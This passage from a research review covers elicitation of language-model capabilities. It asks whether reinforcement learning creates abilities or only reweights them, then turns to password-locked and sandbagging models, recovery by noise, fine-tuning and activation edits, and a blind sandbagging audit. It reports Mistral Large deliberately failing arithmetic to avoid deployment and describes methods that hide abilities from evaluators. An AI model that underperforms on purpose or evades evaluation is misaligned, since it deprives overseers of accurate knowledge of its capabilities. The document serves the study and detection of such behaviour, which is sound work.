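The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p0, and β sets the size of the penalty. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the solution to this problem to analyze what training can change. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

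R(y) − β·(log[q(y)/p0(y)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every reply. That factor only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

q(y) ∝ p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose correct replies earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the reference model is right 1% of the time. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct reply by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. With β = 0.1, the probability rises to 99.6%. The training only reweighted replies the model already gave, even though a jump from 1% to 99.6% looks like a new ability. The reward adds a constant to the starting log odds, much as steering does in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

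If p0(y) is zero, then q(y) is zero too, whatever the reward. Transformers do not give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is whether training ever samples a correct reply. If one reply in a billion is correct at the start, a training run with a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of producing a correct reply to reward.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding success on easy problems can make success on harder ones more likely, until the model solves some of those and earns rewards for them too. Reinforcement learning might in this way lead the model to replies it would almost never have produced at the start, though whether this happens in practice has to be tested.

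### Whether untrained models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that training sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each of two problems has a pass@1 (expected share solved in one attempt) of 10% and a pass@64 (expected share solved at least once in 64 attempts) of nearly 100%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

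Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, saw a small version of this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 30 mathematics problems, training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is a single problem, so it is weak evidence of narrowing. A more informative result is that the ten problems the base model never solved stayed unsolved after training.

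Similar results hold for factual recall, where reasoning plays almost no part. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, rewarding only correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the originals did with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, the gap was much smaller.

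Yang and colleagues also grouped the test questions that the original models had missed according to how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples. Training fixed about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples. It also fixed 6% to 13% of those with none, even though the models had never trained on those facts. The right answers to these questions may still have had a small probability before training, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% fails to appear in 128 samples more than half the time. The training can hardly have taught the missing facts, so it probably improved recall in general. It produced no consistent gain on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the original models scored only 4% to 5%.

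Some studies of mathematical reasoning do find new successes. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some with no success in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the average did not show the gain.

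Some problems must have had no successes at first only by chance, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. But the same study also trained only on groups of eight attempts that had all failed, and this raised average pass@256 above the base model's, which chance in the first measurement cannot explain. With no correct attempts to reward, the training presumably made common mistakes less likely, which left more probability for everything else. That still fits a reweighting account, though it suggests that a fixed number of samples can understate what the base model could do.

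### Agents that search in several rounds

The best evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from agents, models that use tools over several rounds before answering. *KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes training the model GLM 4.5 Air to search document collections. One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts. Graders score each report by how many of the expected points it covers, so the researchers used max@k, the best score among k attempts, instead of pass@k. Three rounds of training improved max@k at every k tested. The trained model's score with one attempt matched the original's with eight, and its score with two exceeded the original's with sixteen.

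Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the model learned something beyond what the base model knew, which is how the researchers interpret this result. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt appears in sixteen attempts only 15% of the time. In the factual recall experiments, the trained models were also ahead at every k up to 64, and the gap narrowed only at larger k.

A second version of the agent, trained to identify an entity from several clues, solved 37% of the questions in the training set that the original had failed sixteen times in a row, even though the researchers had not trained it on those questions. The same objection applies here, because the original would probably have solved some of them in another sixteen attempts. The second version could still solve every question that the original always solved, so the training seems to have helped without greatly narrowing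 the range of questions the agent could answer.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, made a closer comparison with more attempts per question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 200 questions, once by reinforcement learning and once on expert demonstrations for the same questions. They gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 "bridge" questions, with up to five searches per attempt. A bridge question might ask for the nationality of a film's director, which the model can search for only after finding the director's name. They also tested comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and mathematics problems without a search tool.

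| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Original | Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning was slightly worse than the original with one attempt (33.5% versus 36.3%). It overtook the original at around four attempts and led by four points with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do.

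The evidence for this is weak. The trained model solved five bridge questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other missed.

The evidence from the comparison with demonstrations is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the demonstration-trained model missed, and missed only one that the other solved. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Demonstrations also cut the average number of different search sequences in 64 attempts from 40 to 15. A researcher who used demonstrations to elicit this ability would have underestimated the model.

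### Where to draw the boundary

Zhai and colleagues try to reconcile the two sets of findings by adding a second dimension to pass@k, the number T of rounds of tool use an agent is allowed. They define a model's capability boundary at depth T as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts of at most T rounds each. For a bridge question, extra attempts with one search each are a poor substitute for a second search within the same attempt. Training could therefore expand the boundary for agents even if, in mathematics, it only makes a model more reliable.

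Taken literally, this definition puts every problem inside every model's boundary, because no text has a probability of exactly zero and unlimited attempts would eventually succeed (unless the sampling method discards improbable tokens). Zhai and colleagues measured the boundary at 64 attempts. Their other results also suggest reweighting. Both the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning stopped benefiting from extra searches after two rounds, and the researchers conclude that training shifted probability among strategies the original model already had.

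Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget, rather than with unlimited sampling. They call training elicitation if it makes these behaviors more reliable, and creation if it extends the set. They rewrite the penalized-reward problem as minimizing a "free energy" and compare the model's behaviors to a landscape. Common behaviors lie in basins and rare ones in the tails, and ordinary reward training can amplify both. Other behaviors lie behind barriers, where the model must get through a series of unlikely steps before it earns any reward. Reaching these takes search, feedback on intermediate steps, or tools. Behaviors with no support at all require new information.

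Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A full attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries, so pass@256 is about 0.3%. If a checker could confirm each step before the model went on, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. Li and Liu would place this near the creation end of their scale. An evaluator might reasonably disagree, since the model wrote every step and the checker only chose which attempts to keep.

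The account also applies to demonstrations. For penalized rewards to produce the same distribution as a set of demonstrations, each reply y would need a reward of β·log[p_demo(y)/p0(y)], where p_demo(y) is its probability among the demonstrations. This reward grows without limit as p0(y) approaches zero. Demonstrations can therefore push a model towards text it would never have sampled, so training on them may elicit an ability or create one, depending on where the demonstrations came from.

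Accessible support is a helpful idea, but Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no unique way to estimate it. It depends on the budget, so the same training could count as creation for someone who can make 100 attempts and as elicitation for someone who can make 100,000.

Qu's proposal is easier to test. It distinguishes whether the untrained model can produce complete solutions within a feasible number of attempts from whether it can carry out each part of a solution when asked for that part alone. If the model produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning should amplify them. If it can carry out only the separate parts, the problem is to combine them, as with the arithmetic models that computed the right sum but did not use it to check an answer. If it cannot carry out some of the parts, it has to learn those first.

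Qu tested this on three small models, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 41728 into 17284 and then 47284. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G. Before reinforcement learning, Qu trained copies of each model on different mixtures of single operations and combinations. The table shows pass@64 before reinforcement learning and pass@1 after it.

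| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, 300 combinations | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

Two of the three models that had mastered the operations F and G separately never learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, because they never produced a correct combination to reward. A hundred examples of combinations made correct attempts common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

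Gemma, an apparent exception, learned despite having no success on the test problems. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was evidently enough to start the learning. Without the training logs, a researcher could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning had created the ability from nothing.

The second property was less informative. Models that had seen G only within combinations scored about 0% when asked to apply G alone, although they used it correctly in some full solutions. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that testing the parts improves on predictions made from full solutions alone. The tasks were also artificial, and the models were small. Still, the experiment shows how reinforcement learning can fail on a task even when the model has mastered its parts, so such a failure is poor evidence that the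 model lacks them.

### Signs that training released an ability

None of these definitions gives a clean test, but they suggest several signs to look for.

Releasing an ability the model already has should take few examples. Donoway and colleagues explain why a single example can be enough. If a model is equally likely to do a task in any of 1,024 ways, an example that fits only one of them resolves 10 bits of uncertainty. Teaching a new ability usually takes enough examples to cover the subject. If a task depends on 50 separate facts and each training example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all.

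One proposed way to distinguish releasing an ability from teaching it is to measure excess description length, the amount of information the model absorbs in training. Before training on each example, we record how many bits the model needs to encode the right answer, which is 8 bits if it gives that answer a probability of 1/256. We add up these bits and subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples. If the model needs 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits on four training examples and the final model needs 1 bit per new example, the model has absorbed 12 − 4 = 8 bits. If the number of bits needed instead falls evenly from 8 to 1 over 100 examples, the model has absorbed about 350 bits. The first pattern looks more like release. In the theory, a task with many parts to teach also has a phase in which each additional example contributes more than the last, as the examples come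 close to covering all the parts.

Learning speed seems to reflect what a model already holds. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their code numbers. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the model already held the code but did not reliably output it.

A few examples can also teach something small, such as one fact or a simple rule, so quick learning is convincing evidence of release only when the ability is much too large to fit in the examples. A model may also improve quickly because it has learned to put its answer where the grader looks, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Slow learning does not rule out release, since reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts to find the first success. Researchers have also tried this test on models trained to hide an ability,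 with as few as one training example.

Gains on untrained tasks also suggest that fine-tuning released an existing ability, because training on one subject cannot directly teach the content of another. Yang and colleagues found that training on one set of factual questions improved recall on others, except when SimpleQA was involved. The agent that Databricks trained only on biomedical reports also improved at listing entities from encyclopedia text, with its score rising from 45.9 to 50.8.

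However, improvement across many tasks mainly rules out memorization. A model that has newly learned a general method would also improve on many tasks. Databricks' entity-finding agent became better at summarizing its own search history. When the original model did the searching and the trained one only wrote these summaries, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. The skill carried over to another model's searches, but it is hard to say whether training released it or taught it. Conversely, a released ability may be too narrow to improve other tasks. If training releases one chemical procedure, we shouldn't expect the model to get better at history.

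A control model can help to distinguish releasing an ability from teaching it. If another model starts with a similar score and gains much less from the same training, the training alone was probably not enough to teach the task. For example, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two checkpoints of OLMo, copies saved at different points in its original training. Both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

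Mao and colleagues also replaced the reward with a coin toss, so that it carried no information about which answers were correct. In one test, even the questions were random tokens, and only the instruction to solve a math problem remained. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Picking the best run uses the correct answers, but a choice among 32 runs supplies at most 5 bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic. The model must have had most of the ability beforehand.

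A lack of improvement under random rewards is much weaker evidence about whether the model already had the ability. Average changes from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of OLMo's training. A checkpoint from just before that stage gained only 4.3 points on average from random rewards, but 79.5 points from correct ones.

In the control comparison, the model that gains more may have had stronger general abilities rather than the tested ability. A student who knows algebra will learn physics faster than one who doesn't, even if neither knows any physics. It is also unclear how to match the models. If we match them on the test being studied, a model that underperforms on purpose will be paired with a much weaker one, and it may gain more because it is stronger in general. If we match them on other tests, they may still have learned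 different things about the subject. The ideal control would be a copy of the same model that had never seen the relevant material, but producing one is expensive.

Finally, if the untrained model succeeds rarely, training may only have made those successes common. This is the most direct sign, and it fits both the penalized-reward formula and Qu's experiment. It is unreliable when lucky guesses count as successes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 attempts, so the reasoning behind the successes has to be checked. Guessing matters much less on long tasks, but even a capable model may need an impractical number of attempts to succeed once.

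Finding no successes is harder to interpret. Gemma never solved a test problem in 64 attempts, but its few successes elsewhere were enough for it to learn. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1.2% for 256 attempts. Sampling is also reliable only if the model's failures are due to chance. A model that has learned to fail on purpose may never succeed, however many attempts it gets, even though it still has the ability.

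## Recovering abilities that models were trained to hide

When an intervention fails on an ordinary model, researchers often cannot tell whether the method was too weak or the model lacked the ability. They can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability and keeping a way to switch it back on. They then know what the model can do, and can measure how much of the hidden performance each elicitation method recovers.

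### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the usual design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password contains no information about how to do the task, so any improvement it brings must come from abilities the model already had.

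Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary would not be a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words, because the prompt supplies the ability. A locked model possesses its hidden ability in this sense, since the password is a prompt that works. These experiments therefore test whether an intervention can substitute for a prompt that nobody knows. They can't show that an intervention elicits abilities that no prompt could elicit.

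Fine-tuning without the password worked well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of code. Demonstrations from one subject also recovered hidden performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used.

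Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability, because the locked model still occasionally wrote a correct program. It did worse on competition mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to produce random tokens unless given the password, there were no correct answers to reward.

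An ability that a model hides for other reasons might be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well when given the password, which probably made the ability easier to recover. They also added most of the locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To test whether this mattered, they trained small transformers with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still only a small number.

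### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tried a method that needs none, which was to add random numbers to a model's weights and test it again. Noise should lower an ordinary model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score if it damages whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the ability.

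The researchers calculated an improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. The ratio was at most about 1.14 for models trying their best and ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models told to underperform.

These ratios can exaggerate how much ability the noise recovers. Suppose a model deliberately gets four-option questions wrong and scores 5%. If noise makes it guess at random, it will score 25%, a ratio of 5, without having shown any knowledge. This objection does not apply to word problems with numerical answers, because random guesses would almost never be right. The ratios on those problems were about 1.8 for two models told to underperform, and 5 for a password-locked one.

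Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, underperformed on arithmetic questions although nobody had trained it or told it to. Its instructions were to do its best, but it also saw a developer's note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and in some wrong answers it wrote that it was failing on purpose to stay below the threshold. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30. These were the best results from many noise levels and random draws, so some luck was involved, but the same search raised the score by only 7.5% when the note instead warned against a low score.

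### Setting a coordinate instead of adding to it

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities in an earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, but adding a steering vector did not. They thought a different edit might succeed.

They compute the usual difference of averages, here between a model's honest and underperforming states, and scale it to length 1 to get v. The quantity h·v is the state's coordinate along this direction. Ordinary steering moves every state by the same amount along v, while reference-grafting moves every state to the same coordinate:

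h → h − (h·v)·v + t·v

The middle term removes the current coordinate, and the last term replaces it with t, the average coordinate in the honest runs. The value of t is the same for every question.

In a small Qwen model with a password lock, the coordinate was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Le and colleagues measured accuracy at a series of values between these two. As the coordinate increased, accuracy stayed low at first and then rose steeply, with the midpoint of the rise at about +31, or 61% of the way from −28 to +68. Setting the coordinate to zero, a common way to delete a direction, covers only 29% of that distance. This is short of the midpoint, so most of the ability stays hidden.

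The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered for five of the eleven models tested. A value above 100% means the model scored slightly higher than it did with the password.

| Model | Set to honest value | Fine-tuning | Set to zero | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
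| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |

Reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap across all eleven models, about the same as fine-tuning. Noise recovered at most 3% and a random direction at most 1%. Setting the coordinate to zero worked well only in some models, such as those whose honest value was already close to zero.

Reference-grafting also needs little data. Two pairs of honest and underperforming runs were enough to find a direction that recovered 97% of the gap in two of the models. The choice of layers matters more. Le and colleagues edited up to five layers, choosing them one at a time to bring the model's answers as close as possible to its honest answers. In Llama-3-8B, editing the chosen layers recovered all of the gap, editing the same number of random layers recovered 74%, and editing all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered 45%.

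It is less clear that setting the coordinate made the difference. Adding 96·v to a state whose coordinate is −28 also moves it to +68, and the main comparison includes deletion, noise and random directions, but not an addition of this size at the same layers. Setting does correct for differences between questions and avoids overshooting when a researcher edits several layers in a row. But the earlier failures might also have come from too little strength or a poor choice of layers.

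The hidden abilities may also have been easy to recover. The gaps between locked and honest accuracy ranged from 77 to 98 points, so every locked model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and most scored far below it. A model can only do this consistently if it has some information about which answer is right and uses it to avoid that answer. The locked models were therefore still computing this information, and the edit only had to change how they used it. A model that imitates a weaker one does not have to work out the right answer.

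Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the reweighting view, under which the behavior must already be plausible for the prompt. A locked model that scored about 2% without the password scored over 90% after a fixed edit. As with Tsui's results, though, the right answer might have been only slightly less likely before the edit than the answer the model gave.

### When fine-tuning did worse than a prompt

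Le and colleagues also tested locked models released by the makers of the earlier benchmark. Reference-grafting recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two Mistral models, but only 44% in a Gemma model.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested other methods on password-locked Mistral models from the same benchmark. They grouped attention heads whose outputs vary together across questions. They then selected the heads that lost the most connections to their own group when the model underperformed, and trained a small edit to those heads' outputs.

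| Method | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Trained edit to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Someone who relied on fine-tuning would have greatly underestimated what these models could do. The fine-tuning may have used too few demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Putting five solved examples in the prompt (last row) did about as well as the best internal edit or better, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

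In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told four unmodified models to underperform and then switched off the selected heads at the last token of the prompt. This recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. The size of the gain varied between models. Switching off heads can't add knowledge of the subject, so the restored accuracy must come from the rest of the model.

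### One direction for each way of hiding

Le and colleagues found that the direction depended on how they had made the model underperform, and hardly at all on the subject. When they locked a model on two subjects, a direction computed from one subject recovered nearly as much performance on the other. For example, a direction computed from grade-school science questions unlocked answers about hazardous biology. An evaluator could therefore compute the direction from a harmless subject and use it on a dangerous one.

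But a direction computed from a model told to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model fine-tuned to underperform, and was nearly perpendicular to that model's own direction. Models that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning had a third direction, which worked just as well within those models (95% to 101% of the gap). An evaluator who does not know why a model is underperforming therefore cannot rely on a direction computed by telling it to fail.

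The same team studied why the choice of layer matters. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) proposes that early layers add a signal to underperform and that a later layer uses this signal to select an answer. If researchers edit the coordinate too early, later layers restore the signal. If they edit it too late, a wrong answer has already been selected, and the rest of the model's state carries it forward. A single edit should be enough within some range of layers in between.

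A single edit closed at least 70% of the performance gap in 28 of 33 runs on models taught to underperform through instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The best layer to edit correlated strongly (0.84) with the layer where the signal grew most, but the boundaries were only approximate. In one Llama model, the signal peaked at layer 15 and the answer seemed to form near layer 22, yet a single edit worked at any layer from 11 to 19.

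In one Qwen model, the signal was still growing after the answer had started to form, and editing one layer recovered only 44% of the gap. Editing five layers recovered 76%, and editing every candidate layer recovered 95%. In a Mistral model, the signal and the answer both seemed to develop over the same fifteen or so layers, and editing all of them recovered only 16%.

Longer answers are similarly difficult, because a model can underperform a little at every word. Reference-grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialized for code, but only 39% in a general model, which also became worse at writing code with the password. Le and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning to underperform while writing freely. In three of four usable runs, they found no edit that both restored the ability and kept the text fluent.

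### Doing without an honest reference

The largest practical obstacle is getting examples of the model answering honestly, which researchers need to compute v and t. A model that hides its ability does not provide them. Researchers can get them from a password-locked model by using the password, but nobody would have it in a real evaluation. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, the edit recovered only about 28% of the gap.

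Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, replaced the honest examples with correct answers. They took the locked model's scores for the four options on each of 40 multiple-choice questions and set a target in which the right option scored 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong one. They then searched for a single vector that moved the scores towards these targets when added to the model's state on all 40 questions. This gave them artificial "honest" states from which to compute v and t.

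An edit that matched every target exactly overfit, giving 92% accuracy on the 40 questions but 61% on new ones. Using only the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores gave 84% and 85%. The six locked models had averaged 5% before the edit. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions brought them to 88%, and they scored 92% when they answered honestly.

The edit can hardly have taught the models science, because the answers to 40 four-option questions carry only 80 bits of information. A version of the method that used a single question raised accuracy from 4% to 59% in one Qwen model instructed to answer incorrectly. The answer to one question carries 2 bits, just enough to indicate that the model should choose right answers instead of wrong ones.

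The new direction was almost perpendicular to the one computed from honest runs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.05 (random directions gave 0.01). It also recovered the hidden ability in two models where the direction from honest runs had failed. At least two unrelated edits can therefore recover the same ability, so a successful edit does not show that researchers have found the mechanism that suppressed it. This doesn't matter much to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do. The more serious limit is that the method needs correct answers, which may not exist for the hardest or most dangerous tasks.

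### An ability that fixed edits could not reach

Reference-grafting failed on models that had gone through representation rerouting, also called circuit-breaking. This training pushes a model's internal states away from their original values on chosen inputs, in this case prompts without the password. The edit recovered 99% of the gap with a plain password lock but −11% after rerouting, meaning it made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% after rerouting.

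With the password, the rerouted model scored within 4 points of the original, so the ability was still there. Le and colleagues then fitted a more complex edit that closely reproduced the honest states at the layers it changed, but this recovered none of the ability. They think that the rerouting acts again in later layers and undoes any fixed change made before them. This is a clear case of a whole family of internal edits failing to recover an intact ability.

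The choice of score can hide such a failure, as Le and colleagues found with a released rerouted model. Reference-grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer option the model ranked highest. But when they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for only 35%.

Tan and colleagues did unlock rerouted models with a different method. As a transformer reads a prompt, its attention heads store two vectors for every token, a key that determines how much attention the token gets and a value that the heads copy. Tan and colleagues saved the keys and values for the password and inserted them into runs whose prompts did not contain it. This necessarily recovered the whole gap, because the model then performs the same computation as if the password were in the prompt.

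More surprisingly, keys and values from an incorrect password in the same format worked just as well, while leaving out the symbols around the correct password reduced recovery to between 60% and 70%. Since inserting these vectors is equivalent to adding the text, typing an incorrect password in the right format should also have unlocked the models, even though none of the fixed edits tested had done so.

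Fine-tuning sometimes recovers abilities hidden by rerouting. On one of the benchmark's two rerouted Mistral models, Niyigaba and colleagues reached 58.4% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 60.8% by writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. On the other, no method they tried exceeded 39.2%. Different methods fail on different locked models, and it is hard to predict which will work.

### A blind audit of five models

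In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. The other had to identify those models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained.

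Of the five models, Cedar and Oak were hiding abilities and the other three were benign. The auditors had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal states. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be hiding something.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
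|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hiding | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hiding | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. Before they could train the models, they concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment. The probabilities they reported probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a model hiding abilities and at most 50% for a benign one. The exact success rate means little with only five models and one team of auditors, but the reasons for the mistakes are informative.

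The auditors relied heavily on prompts in the first phase. They expected changes to the instructions to improve a model hiding its abilities more than a benign one, but some benign models improved more than Cedar, even with irrelevant instructions such as Bible verses. They also used probes trained to recognize deception from internal states. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also responded to harmless features of other models' text, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them.

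The auditors mistook Yew, a weak model, for a strong one. Yew was functionally the same as the small model they had as a trusted reference, but its apparent size led them to expect more of it. As a result, they read its ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of deliberate failure.

Training was much more effective. For each test, the auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model. Cedar improved so much that they became confident it had been hiding its abilities. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on a demonstration. When the researchers did this after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. On the tests where Cedar and Oak were hiding abilities, training on one demonstration always recovered at least as much performance as the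 password did.

### Why detecting is harder than eliciting

The demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the 35 points do not measure how much Oak was holding back. The demonstration may have added the other 22 or so points by teaching Oak something about the challenges, or by bringing out an ability that Oak did not show even with the password.

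Benign models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, which is one reason the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. In that case, the training clearly taught the answer rather than releasing a hidden skill.

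This is not a problem for elicitation, because any improvement helps evaluators learn how dangerous a model could be, whatever its cause. Detection also requires them to determine why the model improved. Flagging every model that gained at least 10 points would have caught Cedar and Oak, but it would also have flagged Baobab and the trusted reference.

False alarms are a greater problem if few models hide their abilities. Suppose one model in a hundred does, and a test flags every such model but also 10% of the others. Among 100 models, it would flag the one that is hiding an ability and about ten that are not, so a flagged model would have only about a 9% chance of hiding one. The test would still be an excellent way to elicit abilities, because it would uncover every hidden ability.

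To find a clearer sign of hidden abilities, Taylor and colleagues checked whether training a model on one task improved its scores on others, as it should if the training removed a general tendency to underperform. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. But the reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems after training on a programming task, so improvement on other tests did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The test could also miss hidden abilities. Training Oak on other subjects did not raise its hacking score, so it looked benign.

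Noise did little better, with an average improvement ratio of 1.09 on tests where Cedar or Oak underperformed and 1.04 where they did not. That difference was too small and inconsistent to classify a model. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any hidden performance either, although earlier studies had found that it could.

A model might also respond to the methods used to catch it, which would make detection harder. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examines how well detectors work against this kind of response.

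Given these results, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested task as a precaution, without first trying to determine whether the models are underperforming. This is sensible when correct demonstrations are available. For open-ended research, there may be no correct answer to demonstrate. Evaluators would then have to rely on reinforcement learning, which requires the model to succeed occasionally, or on transfer from training on other tasks, which did not work for Oak.

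## Internal access in dangerous-capability evaluations

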